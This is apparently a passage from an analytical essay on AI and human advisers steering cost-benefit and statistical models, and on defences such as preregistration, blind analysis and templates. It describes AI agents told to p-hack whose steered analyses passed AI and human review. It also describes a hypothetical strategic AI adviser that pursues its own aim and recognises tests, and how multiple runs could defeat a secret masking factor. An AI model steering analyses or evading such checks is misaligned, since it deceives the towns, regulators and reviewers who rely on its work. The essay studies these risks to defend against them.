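The human experts disagreed with one another a good deal. Taken individually, they passed 69% of the analyses, and their agreement was low, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, using a statistic meant for cases in which most items pass. But suppose that the AI passed 86% of the analyses and the human majority 78%, with no connection at all between their verdicts. They would still agree about 70% of the time:

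0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70

The calculation is rough because the AI's pass rate on these 40 analyses may have been slightly different. It still suggests that the AI reviewer was poor at identifying the analyses that the experts considered flawed. The human pass rate is better evidence that the steered analyses were respectable, though it is based on only 40 of them.

An auditor may do better if it sees the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. The AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' experiment had this access. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three prompts that didn't ask for a search, 53% under the prompt that asked for supporting analyses, and 57% under the prompt that encouraged p-hacking. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but didn't eliminate the difference between the prompts.

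Those agents had been told to search, often did so crudely, and overstated their findings more than the others did. If the transcripts included the instructions, the auditor's job was also unusually easy. The auditor can't be compared directly with Miao's reviewer, who faced subtler steering and saw only a summary. Even so, over 40% of the runs that encouraged p-hacking passed an audit of the whole transcript.

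### Habits without instructions

The default runs aren't a neutral standard either. In Alizadeh's experiment, a random sample of 20 human teams produced about as many significant positive results as negative ones (19% and 22%). Claude Code with the default prompt produced about five times as many significant negative results as positive ones, even though nobody had told it what to find.

Some of this may come from habits that all copies of an agent share. Every Claude Code plan and 19 of the 20 Codex plans chose a narrow group of 17 to 22 rich welfare states, and few considered including Eastern Europe. The human teams chose much more varied groups. Claude Code usually included both measures of immigration in its main model, but none of the 319 models from the sampled human teams included both. These choices may be good, but 20 copies of an agent that share them don't provide 20 independent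 opinions.

If a town checks its AI adviser by running it three times and every run puts the flood probability at 2%, the agreement might reflect the evidence or a habit of preferring one kind of source. A different company's model is a somewhat better check, but the two agents in Alizadeh's experiment shared a habit in how they chose countries.

### From regressions to a flood barrier

None of these five experiments asked an AI for a company valuation, a forecast or a cost-benefit model. The agents worked with existing data and had to accept whatever estimate their chosen regression returned. They could measure immigration by arrivals, for example, but they couldn't type in the effect of arrivals on welfare support. The adviser in the barrier example types in the 2%, along with the discount rate and the life of the wall. This probably leaves more room for steering, but only an experiment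 on such models could settle it, because AI advisers may stick to conventional values, such as a 3% discount rate, more firmly than they stick to any one regression.

The design would be easy to apply to the barrier model. Researchers could request the model on behalf of mayors with different wishes and compare the inputs, equations and final ratio over many runs. Choosing a standard of accuracy would be harder. Allen and Peterson could build the right answer into their hospital data, but nobody knows the right discount rate for 2070. An experimenter could still measure how much the ratio changes with the mayor's wishes without knowing the right answer.

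### Aims that nobody assigned

In all five experiments, people supplied the motive. The user in Allen and Peterson's study said what they wanted to show, and the models' response is close to what this reference calls sycophancy. Miao's study assigned the agents an opinion, so they may just have been playing a partisan scientist. None of the experiments tests for a strategic adviser, which would have an aim of its own.

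Miao's experiment comes close to a related danger, because the opinion was in the system prompt, which the company that deploys an AI usually writes and the user usually doesn't see. A firm that builds flood barriers could offer towns a free AI adviser and describe it in the system prompt as an engineer who believes strongly in barriers, without having to ask for a high ratio. The town would then get a model steered towards the firm's aim, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

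Testing for a strategic adviser would take a different experiment, in which the AI's aim came from somewhere other than the prompt, such as earlier training by the researchers. That aim and the user's interests would have to favour different answers to the task. The researchers would also need to vary whether the AI had reason to think someone was watching.

The existing results bear on whether such an adviser could steer an analysis. Miao's agents explored 100 models in 15 minutes and settled on one that suited their assigned belief, and most of their reports passed review. Their instructions included a list of the kinds of choice to vary and a note that different control variables could reverse the result, but no advice on avoiding suspicion. An AI with an aim of its own might have to draw up that list itself. The experiments do not estimate how likely any AI is to have such an aim.

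## How human modellers with a stake have steered models

For decades, people have built models to help decide whether to buy a drug or build a railway, often for an employer or client who wanted a particular answer. In three fields, researchers have gathered enough cases to look for a pattern.

| Field | Who builds the model, and why they care | Who checks it | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
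| Drugs | Drug companies or analysts they fund, who want insurers to cover the drug | Journal reviewers, insurers and health services | Studies with and without industry money |
| Transport | Promoters and their forecasters, who want approval to build | The governments that decide | Forecasts and outcomes |
| Banking | Banks, which can hold less capital if their loans look safe | Bank supervisors, who must approve each model | Predicted and actual defaults |

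A lopsided pattern of results doesn't prove steering, because honest modellers can share a mistake, and somebody may have picked the most favourable results from a larger set produced honestly.

### Drug companies

Health economists usually measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. If a new drug costs $30,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, its cost-effectiveness ratio is $60,000 per QALY. Payers often compare this ratio with a threshold such as $50,000, so a low ratio helps the manufacturer.

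*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 494 studies from before 2002. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) later summarised its finding that industry-funded studies were more than twice as likely as others to report a cost-effectiveness ratio below $20,000.

Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, covered 8,192 studies, of which industry had wholly or partly funded 2,437. The cost-effectiveness ratio was below $50,000 in 78% of the sponsored studies and 65% of the others. Only 7% of the sponsored studies reported a ratio above $150,000 or found the treatment both worse and more expensive, compared with 19% of the others. After adjusting for the disease, the type of treatment and the study design, sponsored studies had roughly twice the odds of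 reporting a ratio below $50,000 and more than three times the odds of reporting one below $150,000.

Among treatments that worked better and cost more, the ratios in sponsored studies were 33% lower. At that rate, a drug with a ratio of $70,000 in an independent study would have one of about $47,000 in a sponsored study, just under the lowest of the three thresholds that Xie and Zhou tested.

Industry-sponsored studies also differ in structure. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* compared 150 cancer studies and found that the industry-sponsored ones were about two and a half times as likely to be cost-minimisation analyses. These assume the treatments work equally well and compare only their costs, so they can't show that the sponsor's drug works less well.

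Which costs a study counts also affects its ratio. Sponsored studies were less likely to count costs to society, and Xie and Zhou offer the innocent explanation that official guidelines usually recommend counting only the payer's costs. But this can't explain the whole gap between sponsored and other studies. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* found a median ratio of $18,000 in sponsored studies and $31,000 in others when both counted only health-sector costs, and $27,000 against $36,000 when both counted society's.

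Good methods gave little protection against sponsorship bias. The registry that Xie and Zhou used scores each study's quality from 0 to 7. Sponsored studies were more likely than others to score above 5, and the gap was significant among studies that scored above 3. *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy* examined models of breast cancer drugs and found no apparent link between quality and sponsorship. Yet 14 of the 25 sponsored results showed that the treatment was worth its cost, compared with one of the other 23.

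All this could have happened without anyone steering a model. A company that expects a poor ratio can decide not to commission the study, or not to publish it. A manufacturer can also lower its drug's price until an unsteered model gives a ratio under the threshold. Xie and Zhou adjusted for neither possibility, and they couldn't judge whether each study had compared the drug with the right alternative.

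Xie and Zhou found a significant sponsorship gap among analyses that use a model to combine inputs from many sources and project them years ahead, but not among those that use patient records from a clinical trial. They attribute this difference to sponsors choosing favourable inputs, and a modeller does have far more to choose than someone analysing a trial. But selective publication might produce the same difference, because public registers list most trials, while a company can drop an unwelcome model more quietly.

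The statin studies are also ambiguous. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* reports that every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's statin good value against every alternative it was compared with, including rival statins. Two rival drugs can't each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices, but the studies may have covered different patients and prices, or each company may have published only the comparisons that fairly favoured its drug.

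Researchers could separate steering from these explanations by giving a sponsored team and an independent team the same drug, price and comparator. The distinction matters less to a payer who has only one published study. Unless a lower price explains the gap between sponsored and independent results, the payer should expect the cost-effectiveness ratio in a sponsored study to be too low, whether or not steering is the cause.

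### Railways and roads

A consultant who commented on Pannell Discussions said that some clients for benefit-cost analysis are curious about what their project is worth, while others want a big number that might attract funding. In transport, forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

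Promoters object that the project often changes after the decision to build. The Los Angeles Blue Line gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so the final cost paid for a better railway than the one in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters routinely leave out things they know the project will need. If so, the promoters are steering the estimate by omission. Regulators can also steer an estimate by leaving out benefits. Sinden (2019) reports in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* that in 2017 EPA cut its estimate of a wetlands rule's benefits by 85% to 90% by moving benefits it had previously counted into the unquantifiable category.

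In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) compared forecast traffic with actual traffic in the first year of operation.

| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 25 | 183 |
| Average difference between actual and forecast traffic | −51% | +9.5% |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

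Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded two German lines from the rail figures as outliers. With those lines included, traffic was 40% below forecast on average instead of 51%. The researchers published both results, so readers can see how much the exclusion matters.

The errors in cost and traffic compound. If a railway's benefits are proportional to its passengers, 51% fewer passengers and a 45% higher cost reduce its benefit-cost ratio to about a third of the forecast. A line forecast to return $3 of benefits per dollar of cost would only just break even.

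### Lying, optimism or selection

In their 2002 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that cost underestimation is "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". They argue that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true figure, as errors in road traffic forecasts roughly do. Honest forecasters should also improve with experience, but rail forecasts were no more accurate at the end of the thirty years than at the start. Rail promoters usually have to compete harder for money than road builders do, so they have more reason to exaggerate.

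The researchers also gathered explanations for the errors in 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail, but not a main one for roads. This is unusually direct evidence of intent, though it isn't clear how many of the explanations were admissions, because some came from the projects' own managers and others from outside researchers, and the data don't fully separate the two. The 2002 paper says that it hasn't conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

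Optimism can produce one-sided errors even when forecasters have nobody to deceive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell Kahneman's story about a team he worked with that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

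Honest forecasters don't always learn from their errors either. The typical error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3% to 55% within a decade, and the forecasts were too low. Forecasters had fitted their models to the oil crises of the 1970s, when traffic fell, and kept the same assumptions after it recovered. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to outdated assumptions rather than deceit, which weakens their inference in other cases that one-sided errors were intentional.

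The most serious challenge comes from Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, who show that unbiased forecasts can produce the same pattern. Write X for a project's true payoff and Y for the forecast. Suppose that forecasts are right on average across all proposals, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If a higher forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, then among the projects that do go ahead

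E(Y − X | built) > 0

Suppose a hundred towns are each considering a flood barrier with a true benefit-cost ratio of 1. Honest advisers estimate the ratio with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a town builds only if its estimate is above 1.2. About 16 towns will build, and their estimates will average 1.31. Anyone who later studies the finished barriers will find that the advisers overstated the benefits by nearly a third, though none of them favoured building. A stricter rule makes the apparent bias worse. If towns build only when the estimate is above 1.4, about two will build, and their estimates will average 1.47.

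Selection could explain much of the error in the rail forecasts. Among road projects, the ratio of forecast to actual traffic has a standard deviation of about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that honest rail forecasts were equally noisy and that governments built the 10% of proposals with the best forecasts. If all the proposals were equally good, the forecasts for the chosen projects would typically be twice the actual traffic. If the proposals varied in merit as much as the forecasts varied in error, they would be about 1.6 times the actual traffic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' averages imply forecasts of about 2.1 times the actual traffic without the two German lines and 1.65 times with them.

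This calculation is rough, because nobody knows how many proposals governments turned down. Governments also choose railways for reasons unrelated to the forecast, which would weaken the selection effect. But the calculation shows that the size of the rail error isn't enough to prove lying. The contrast with roads doesn't prove it either, because stiffer competition for funds increases both the temptation to exaggerate and the effect of selection.

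Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, and selection can't explain why people in the industry named slanted forecasts as a cause. Most likely deception and selection both played a part, in unknown proportions. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* found biased estimates again in a larger dataset, but a larger dataset doesn't show how much each contributed, because the outcome is known only for projects that somebody chose to build.

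### Banks and their own risk models

In German banking, researchers could compare estimates of the same quantity made with and without a stake in the answer. A bank has to hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses when borrowers default. Until 2007, the rules gave nearly all corporate loans the same risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank needs for each euro it lends. After that, banks could choose to use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight.

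Supervisors had to approve every model, and could do so only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. They also carried out inspections, and banks had to test their models against actual defaults each year. These checks were much stronger than those usually applied to a drug study or a rail forecast.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) studied the 45 large German banks that chose this option. The banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank estimated its borrowers' default probabilities, but the estimates didn't affect how much capital the bank needed.

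| Corporate loans, 2008–2012 | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range across years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The approved models predicted fewer defaults, but more occurred. The estimates that did not affect capital were close to the actual default rate in the first year and slightly too high after that.

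The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways. Banks first moved the portfolios for which they had the most data, though that should have made the approved models more accurate. Behn and colleagues also compared loans made to the same company in the same year by two banks, when only one had moved its loans to the new system. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but the bank whose capital depended on the estimate tended to report a lower figure.

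The underestimates were also larger for safe borrowers, where banks had a stronger incentive to underestimate. Under the rules, a small cut in the estimate saves a bank much more capital when the borrower is safe than when the borrower is risky. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was also worse at banks that could estimate more of the quantities in the formula themselves.

Selection might also explain some of this. Once the new system was in place, banks expanded their lending most to companies with low estimated risk. Some of those estimates would have been too low through honest error, so the banks would have lent more to companies whose risk they had underestimated, much as governments may have chosen railways whose traffic had been overestimated. Comparing two loans to the same company reduces this problem but may not remove it, since a bank with a higher estimate might not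 have made the loan.

The interest rates are harder to explain as honest error. A bank that believed its low estimates should have charged these borrowers less, but the banks charged more. This suggests they knew about risks that didn't show up in the estimates they gave the supervisor. Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from company accounts, for a smaller set of loans. They also acknowledge that a bank with little competition could charge more for that reason alone.

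Together, these findings are the best evidence of steering in the three fields. But they describe an average, so they can't show that a particular bank steered a particular model. They also don't establish how the banks did it. The banks may have chosen convenient data or equations, or relied on loan officers, who could override a model's output.

### What carries over to an AI adviser

The human cases suggest that a model can favour the interests of whoever chose its equations and inputs, and still get past reviewers who have good reason to be careful. An AI adviser could use those choices in the same way, but we can't tell from these cases how often it would want to.

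Searching for a model that gives the desired conclusion costs much less with AI. For the largest transport projects, the traffic forecast alone can cost several hundred thousand euros, according to Eliasson and Fosgerau, while the agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment fitted 100 statistical models for $1.68. People could already change the inputs of a finished model cheaply. AI probably makes a bigger difference to the cost of trying other model structures, because building a second model from scratch used to cost about as much as building the first.

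Cheap models also make overestimation worse when the selection is honest. A town that could once afford to assess three flood schemes can now have an AI assess a thousand and pick the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio. If the schemes are equally good and the errors independent, the winner's estimate will be too high by 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.8 for the best of three. The town will be disappointed more often even if its adviser is honest, so disappointment becomes weaker evidence of steering.

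An honest AI can also reproduce results that people have steered. For example, it might take a typical ratio from the published drug studies, three in ten of which industry helped to fund.

Concern for their reputations did little to make rail forecasters more accurate, and their forecasts were no better after thirty years. Clients pay for a forecast long before anyone can count the passengers. This delay matters even more with AI, because a developer may replace a model several times before the town learns whether its barrier was worthwhile. But the developer's reputation outlasts each model, and the developer could lose many customers at once after a public failure.

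Liability also works differently for an AI. A planner can lose a job or professional standing, and a supervisor can refuse to approve a bank's model. An AI has no licence or savings to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it, the company that deployed it or the person who signed off its work. Any of them may not know that the model favours one conclusion.

When hundreds of towns use the same AI system, their models may all have the same bias, so agreement between a town's flood model and its neighbours' is weak evidence that the model is right. But a shared system is much easier to test. Behn and colleagues needed a change in the law and a central bank's loan records to see what happened when a bank gained a stake in its own estimate, while a researcher testing an AI only has to reword the request. However, an AI adviser that acts strategically might recognise the test,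 whereas the rail forecasters had little reason to expect that anyone would later compare their numbers with the passenger counts.

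## Fixing the model before its answer is known

A specification search only works if the adviser can change the model after seeing its answers. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. The adviser records the specification before anyone knows the answer, in a form that nobody can later alter unnoticed, such as a dated entry in a public registry. Medical researchers adopted the practice for clinical trials, and psychologists and economists followed.

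### A plan for the flood barrier

The plan for an experiment only has to cover the analysis, because the experiment will produce the numbers. A modeler also chooses the numbers, so the plan for a model has to say where each one will come from. A rule for finding a number is better than the number itself, because a reviewer can apply the rule and check whether it gives the value used in the model.

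The plan also needs a verdict rule, which says in advance what recommendation will follow from each possible result. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) makes a similar demand of researchers who advise policymakers. They should write a "normative pre-analysis plan" that fixes the policy options, the estimator and the decision rule before they collect data. Without a verdict rule, the adviser can fit the conclusion to the result, as Claude Code did in one of Alizadeh and colleagues' runs. A short plan for the barrier might look like this:

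| What to fix | The town's entry |
|---|---|
| Question and output | Should the town build the barrier, raise the houses or do neither? For each option, the output is benefits minus costs, in today's money. |
| Scope | Count damage to buildings, lost wages and trade, construction and maintenance. Report deaths separately. |
| Equations | Yearly benefit = flood probability × damage × share prevented. Probability and damage stay constant. The program is attached. |
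| Source and rule for each parameter | Flood probability: the national flood agency's latest figure for the town's gauge, or the midpoint if it gives a range. Damage: the county's estimate for buildings, plus 25% for wages and trade. Discount rate: the finance ministry's published rate. Costs, lifespans and shares prevented: the engineers' signed report. |
| Uncertainty | Rerun with each input at both ends of its source's range, first one at a time and then all together. Report every result. |
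| Verdict rule | Recommend the option with the highest output. If it leads by less than $10m, report that the model doesn't settle the question. |
| Permitted changes | Anyone may correct arithmetic, with a note. Any other change is a dated amendment, reported beside the original result. |

Suppose the sources give the values used so far, with maintenance at $1m a year. Raising the houses costs $30m, prevents half of the damage and also lasts fifty years. Compared with doing nothing, the barrier then has a net benefit of $7m and raising the houses has one of $51m, so an adviser following the plan recommends raising the houses. If the plan had left that option out, the adviser would have reported that the model doesn't settle the question. An adviser with no plan could have reported that the barrier's benefits exceed its costs and recommended building it.

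### Whether plans work in practice

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, but only 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan. Registries often ask for little more than a title and a main outcome.

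Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking by comparing the number of results just above the usual threshold for statistical significance with the number just below it. A pile-up just above suggests that authors searched for significance or that journals preferred it. Registration alone made almost no difference. The share of these borderline results that were significant was only two percentage points lower in registered trials, which could easily be chance. Among the registered trials, however, the share was about ten points lower for those with a detailed plan. The researchers also estimated that significant results were 2.1 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones for registered trials without a plan, and 1.4 times as likely for those with one.

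This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for detailed plans. The trials with plans had fewer borderline significant results than other registered trials, but not significantly fewer than unregistered ones. Economists who write detailed plans may also be more careful in other ways. A trial counted as registered if its authors registered it at any time before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began.

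In psychology, registration usually includes a plan. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they still reported significant results about as often as the others and found effects of about the same size.

One likely reason is that researchers don't follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* found that 25 of 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* deviated from their plans, and only one disclosed every deviation. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 psychology studies with their plans and also found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and the rules for excluding data. Many plans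 were too vague for another researcher to carry out, though more detailed templates helped. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) examined 100 meta-analyses, which combine earlier studies. All of them deviated from their plans, typically in nine places, and disclosed few of the changes.

A computer can compare a registered program with the final one in a second and list every line that differs, whereas checking a psychology paper against its plan takes hours of reading and some judgement. A program is also less vague than a prose plan, because it won't run until somebody has specified every equation. But the rules for finding parameters are still written in prose, so they can be as vague as a psychology plan.

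### When a plan helps

In *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2024) work out in theory when a decision-maker gains from asking an analyst for a plan. The analyst could be a drug company that always wants approval, for example, and the decision-maker a regulator. The company can't falsify a result, but it can leave one out because the regulator doesn't know which trials took place.

In one example, a drug company has up to ten results, each a noisy measure of the drug's effect. If the drug does nothing, a regulator who treats the reported results as complete will approve it almost half the time, instead of the intended 5%. The regulator could insist on seeing all ten, but some trials never happen, so good drugs would rarely pass. Under a plan, the company states beforehand which results it will have, and the regulator applies the best test for those results. If one is missing later,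 the regulator assumes the worst about it. This brings the error rate back to 5% and gives good drugs a much better chance of approval.

The plan is useful because the company has private information and its aims conflict with the regulator's. If they shared aims, the company could explain its choices after seeing the data and the regulator could believe it. Kasy and Spiess show that without a plan, the regulator can't use the company's expertise at all, because any claim the company makes after seeing the data could be self-serving. In the best arrangement, the regulator draws up a set of acceptable rules and the company picks one before seeing the data.

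The town could do this by approving three sources for the flood probability and letting the adviser choose one before looking up the figures. This uses what the adviser knows about the quality of each source. The rule about missing results is harder to apply. A regulator knows that the company wants approval, so the worst case is a bad trial result. The town may not know whether its adviser favours or opposes the barrier, so it may not know which result to treat as the worst case.

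The plan can be simple. In a numerical example based on a real experiment, the ideal plan detected an effect 52% of the time and a simple one 50%. When the analyst was unsure which data would be available, the gap was wider, with the ideal plan at 32% and the simple one at 26%.

### Registering a model already chosen

All of this assumes that the analyst writes the plan before seeing the data. For many models, the data are already public. The adviser can look up every source, run many versions of the barrier in private, and then register the version it likes best. The final model will match the plan, and the date on the registration will be genuine. Brodeur and colleagues posted a plan for their own work, but they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory because they can't prove that they posted the plan before doing any analysis.

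The adviser doesn't even need to run the model if it can predict the answers fairly well. Suppose it forecasts the result of each of 1,000 independent specifications and registers the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with the eventual answers, and both follow a normal distribution, the registered model's answer will on average exceed the mean by

r × 3.2 standard deviations

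With perfect forecasts, this gain is the same as from an ordinary search, which raised the barrier's average ratio from 1.03 to about 1.7 in the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.5, the registered model would average 1.35, and if the adviser couldn't predict anything, it would average 1.03. Registration therefore protects the town only to the extent that the adviser can't predict how the specifications will compare.

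The numbers left open when the model is fixed have to be ones that could change the ranking. Leaving open only the price that builders will quote is not enough, because a higher price lowers the ratio of every specification by the same proportion, and the adviser's favourite stays at the top. Flood estimates can be more useful. For example, if three institutes will each publish a new one next month, an adviser who must choose an institute today has almost no way of knowing which estimate will give the result they want.

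### Dividing the work

The town could have an engineer with no stake in the barrier write the model's structure, including whether damage grows and whether to count maintenance. The adviser would only fill in the numbers. This prevents the adviser from steering the result through the equations, but not through the parameters, which alone were enough to double the barrier's ratio.

The next step is to have other people or systems gather the parameters without seeing the output. Someone who never sees the ratio can't tune an input until the ratio reaches 1.5. AI 2027 tried to do this with its own forecasters, who could hardly avoid knowing which way each parameter pushed the date.

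A person who gathers flood damage figures for a barrier project has the same problem. Knowing that higher damage favours the barrier is enough for them to shift the figure in the desired direction. The request should therefore hide its purpose as well as the output. The town could ask how often the river exceeds four metres at a certain gauge, without mentioning a barrier. Even careful blinding can be incomplete. Brodeur and colleagues collected their test results before coding which studies were preregistered, but they usually knew which ones appeared in a registry because the articles said so.

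Having several people gather the inputs is a stronger protection. If a model has sixteen independent inputs of equal influence, a single adviser who supplies them all can move the output by two standard deviations by shifting each input by half a standard deviation. If sixteen people each supply one input and only one of them is steering, the same shift moves the output by an eighth of a standard deviation. To move it by two, that person would have to shift their input by eight standard deviations, which any reviewer would notice.

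This arithmetic depends on the gatherers being independent, and sixteen copies of one AI system may not be. It is better to use systems from different companies, and to use people for the few inputs that matter most.

### Hiding the values

Blind analysis lets the adviser build and test the model without seeing the real answer. Particle physicists often do this by adding a secret number to a measurement and removing it only after they have settled the analysis. For the barrier, a town official could multiply the ratio by a secret factor of 0.7. The adviser would see 0.72 instead of 1.03 and wouldn't know whether the barrier was above break-even, but could still find broken formulas.

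A single secret factor isn't enough, because the adviser could still compare results. The high case would show 1.44, and the adviser would see that it was twice as favourable. If the official drew a new factor for every run, an AI could run the model many times and average the results. With a factor that varied by about 30% from run to run, 100 runs would reveal the ratio to within about 3%. It is safer to give each specification its own factor and reuse it every time the adviser runs that specification.

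Even then, the adviser could work out the barrier's ratio on paper if it knew the inputs. Masking can only work for figures that aren't available elsewhere, such as the town's confidential insurance claims. It also works better when the analyst can't predict how a choice will affect the result. Without the data, an analyst may not know whether leaving out Eastern Europe will strengthen or weaken a link between immigration and welfare support, but the adviser knows that a lower discount rate makes a barrier look better, whatever the claims add up to.

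### Reference cases and floors

An official template takes many of the choices away from the adviser. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, sets a standard group of methods, called the reference case, for the economic models that drug companies submit. The model must count costs to the health and social care system, measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and normally discount both at 3.5% a year. A company can add other analyses if it explains why, but it must also present the reference case.

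A template like this makes models easier to compare and prevents a company from picking the discount rate that suits it. It leaves many other choices open, such as how long a drug's benefit lasts after the trial ends. The drug studies suggest that those choices matter, because the sponsorship gap remained even among studies that included the same kinds of cost.

Bank supervisors instead limit the model's output. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on an output floor that countries are phasing in. The floor applies to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights. Once the floor fully applies, the total from a bank's own models can't count for less than 72.5% of the total from a standard formula. If the formula gives €100bn and the bank's models give €60bn, the bank must hold capital against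 €72.5bn.

The floor limits how far a bank can steer its figure, even if supervisors don't detect the steering. But a bank whose honest figure is €85bn can still steer it down to €72.5bn, and one whose honest figure is €60bn has to hold more capital than its risks justify.

A floor is enough for banks because supervisors know that banks prefer low figures. A town that doesn't know what its adviser wants would need a ceiling as well. If a simple official formula gave the barrier a ratio of 1.03, equally strict limits on both sides would allow anything from 0.75 to 1.42. Those limits would exclude the models that gave 0.51 and 2.06, but the adviser could still choose whether the barrier passed.

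Whoever writes the template can also steer the results of every model that uses it. In 2017, new federal instructions on scope and discounting cut the social cost of carbon for all the agencies that relied on it. Templates are partly protected against this because their authors usually write them in public, before they know most of the projects the templates will cover, and the same discount rate has to apply to projects they like and projects they don't. This protection is weaker for a narrow template. A committee that sets the official lifespan of flood barriers knows whom a longer lifespan will help, and it may include barrier builders. A template also gives the town little protection if the town asks the same AI adviser to draft it.

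### Preregistering for the next model

The barrier's inputs have so far come from published sources, but an AI can also produce the data. The town might have 400 old newspaper reports of storms and ask an AI to label the ones in which water reached the houses. The count then depends on the AI model, the wording of the prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. These choices are all part of the specification, and the adviser can search among them.

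Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much freedom this gives. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94% of the hypotheses where the correct labels showed no effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. When there was a real effect, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%.

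Those figures describe what a researcher who searched deliberately could achieve. An honest researcher who picked one reasonable combination would still reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models tested, and for half with the smallest. Wording the prompt more carefully did little to reduce the risk. Human labels helped more, and using just 100 of them with no AI labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%.

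Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance. The difficulty is the same as with the public flood data, because anyone can try out a released AI model in private before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, get round this by using a model that doesn't exist yet. Their protocol works as follows:

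1. The researcher develops the prompt, settings and analysis on current AI models.
2. The researcher registers all of these, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

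The registration also specifies what counts as a valid output and when to give up on a model and move to the next. The median wait was about ten days for someone who registered on a random day in the period studied.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The answer is none, because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 AI models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or if it picked the second day as the lower-calorie one at least 53% of the time.

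Most hacks failed on the next model released. This happened in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the food diaries (73%). The researchers then followed their own protocol and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Only one of the seven configurations that had worked as hacks on the previous model still worked on Grok 4.20.

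The published results also allow a stricter test, which compares a hack's success on the next model with that of a configuration picked at random. For the food diaries, 27% of hacks carried over, while 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold, so the earlier search gave the researcher almost no advantage. For the reviews, 26% of hacks carried over, against 12% of all combinations, so some of the advantage remained.

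However, the food diary threshold was very low. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, roughly the level needed for significance in a conventional test. Many of the others may have succeeded by luck, which wouldn't carry over to a new model. The experiment supports the principle, but it is weaker evidence of how the protocol would handle a strong, deliberate hack.

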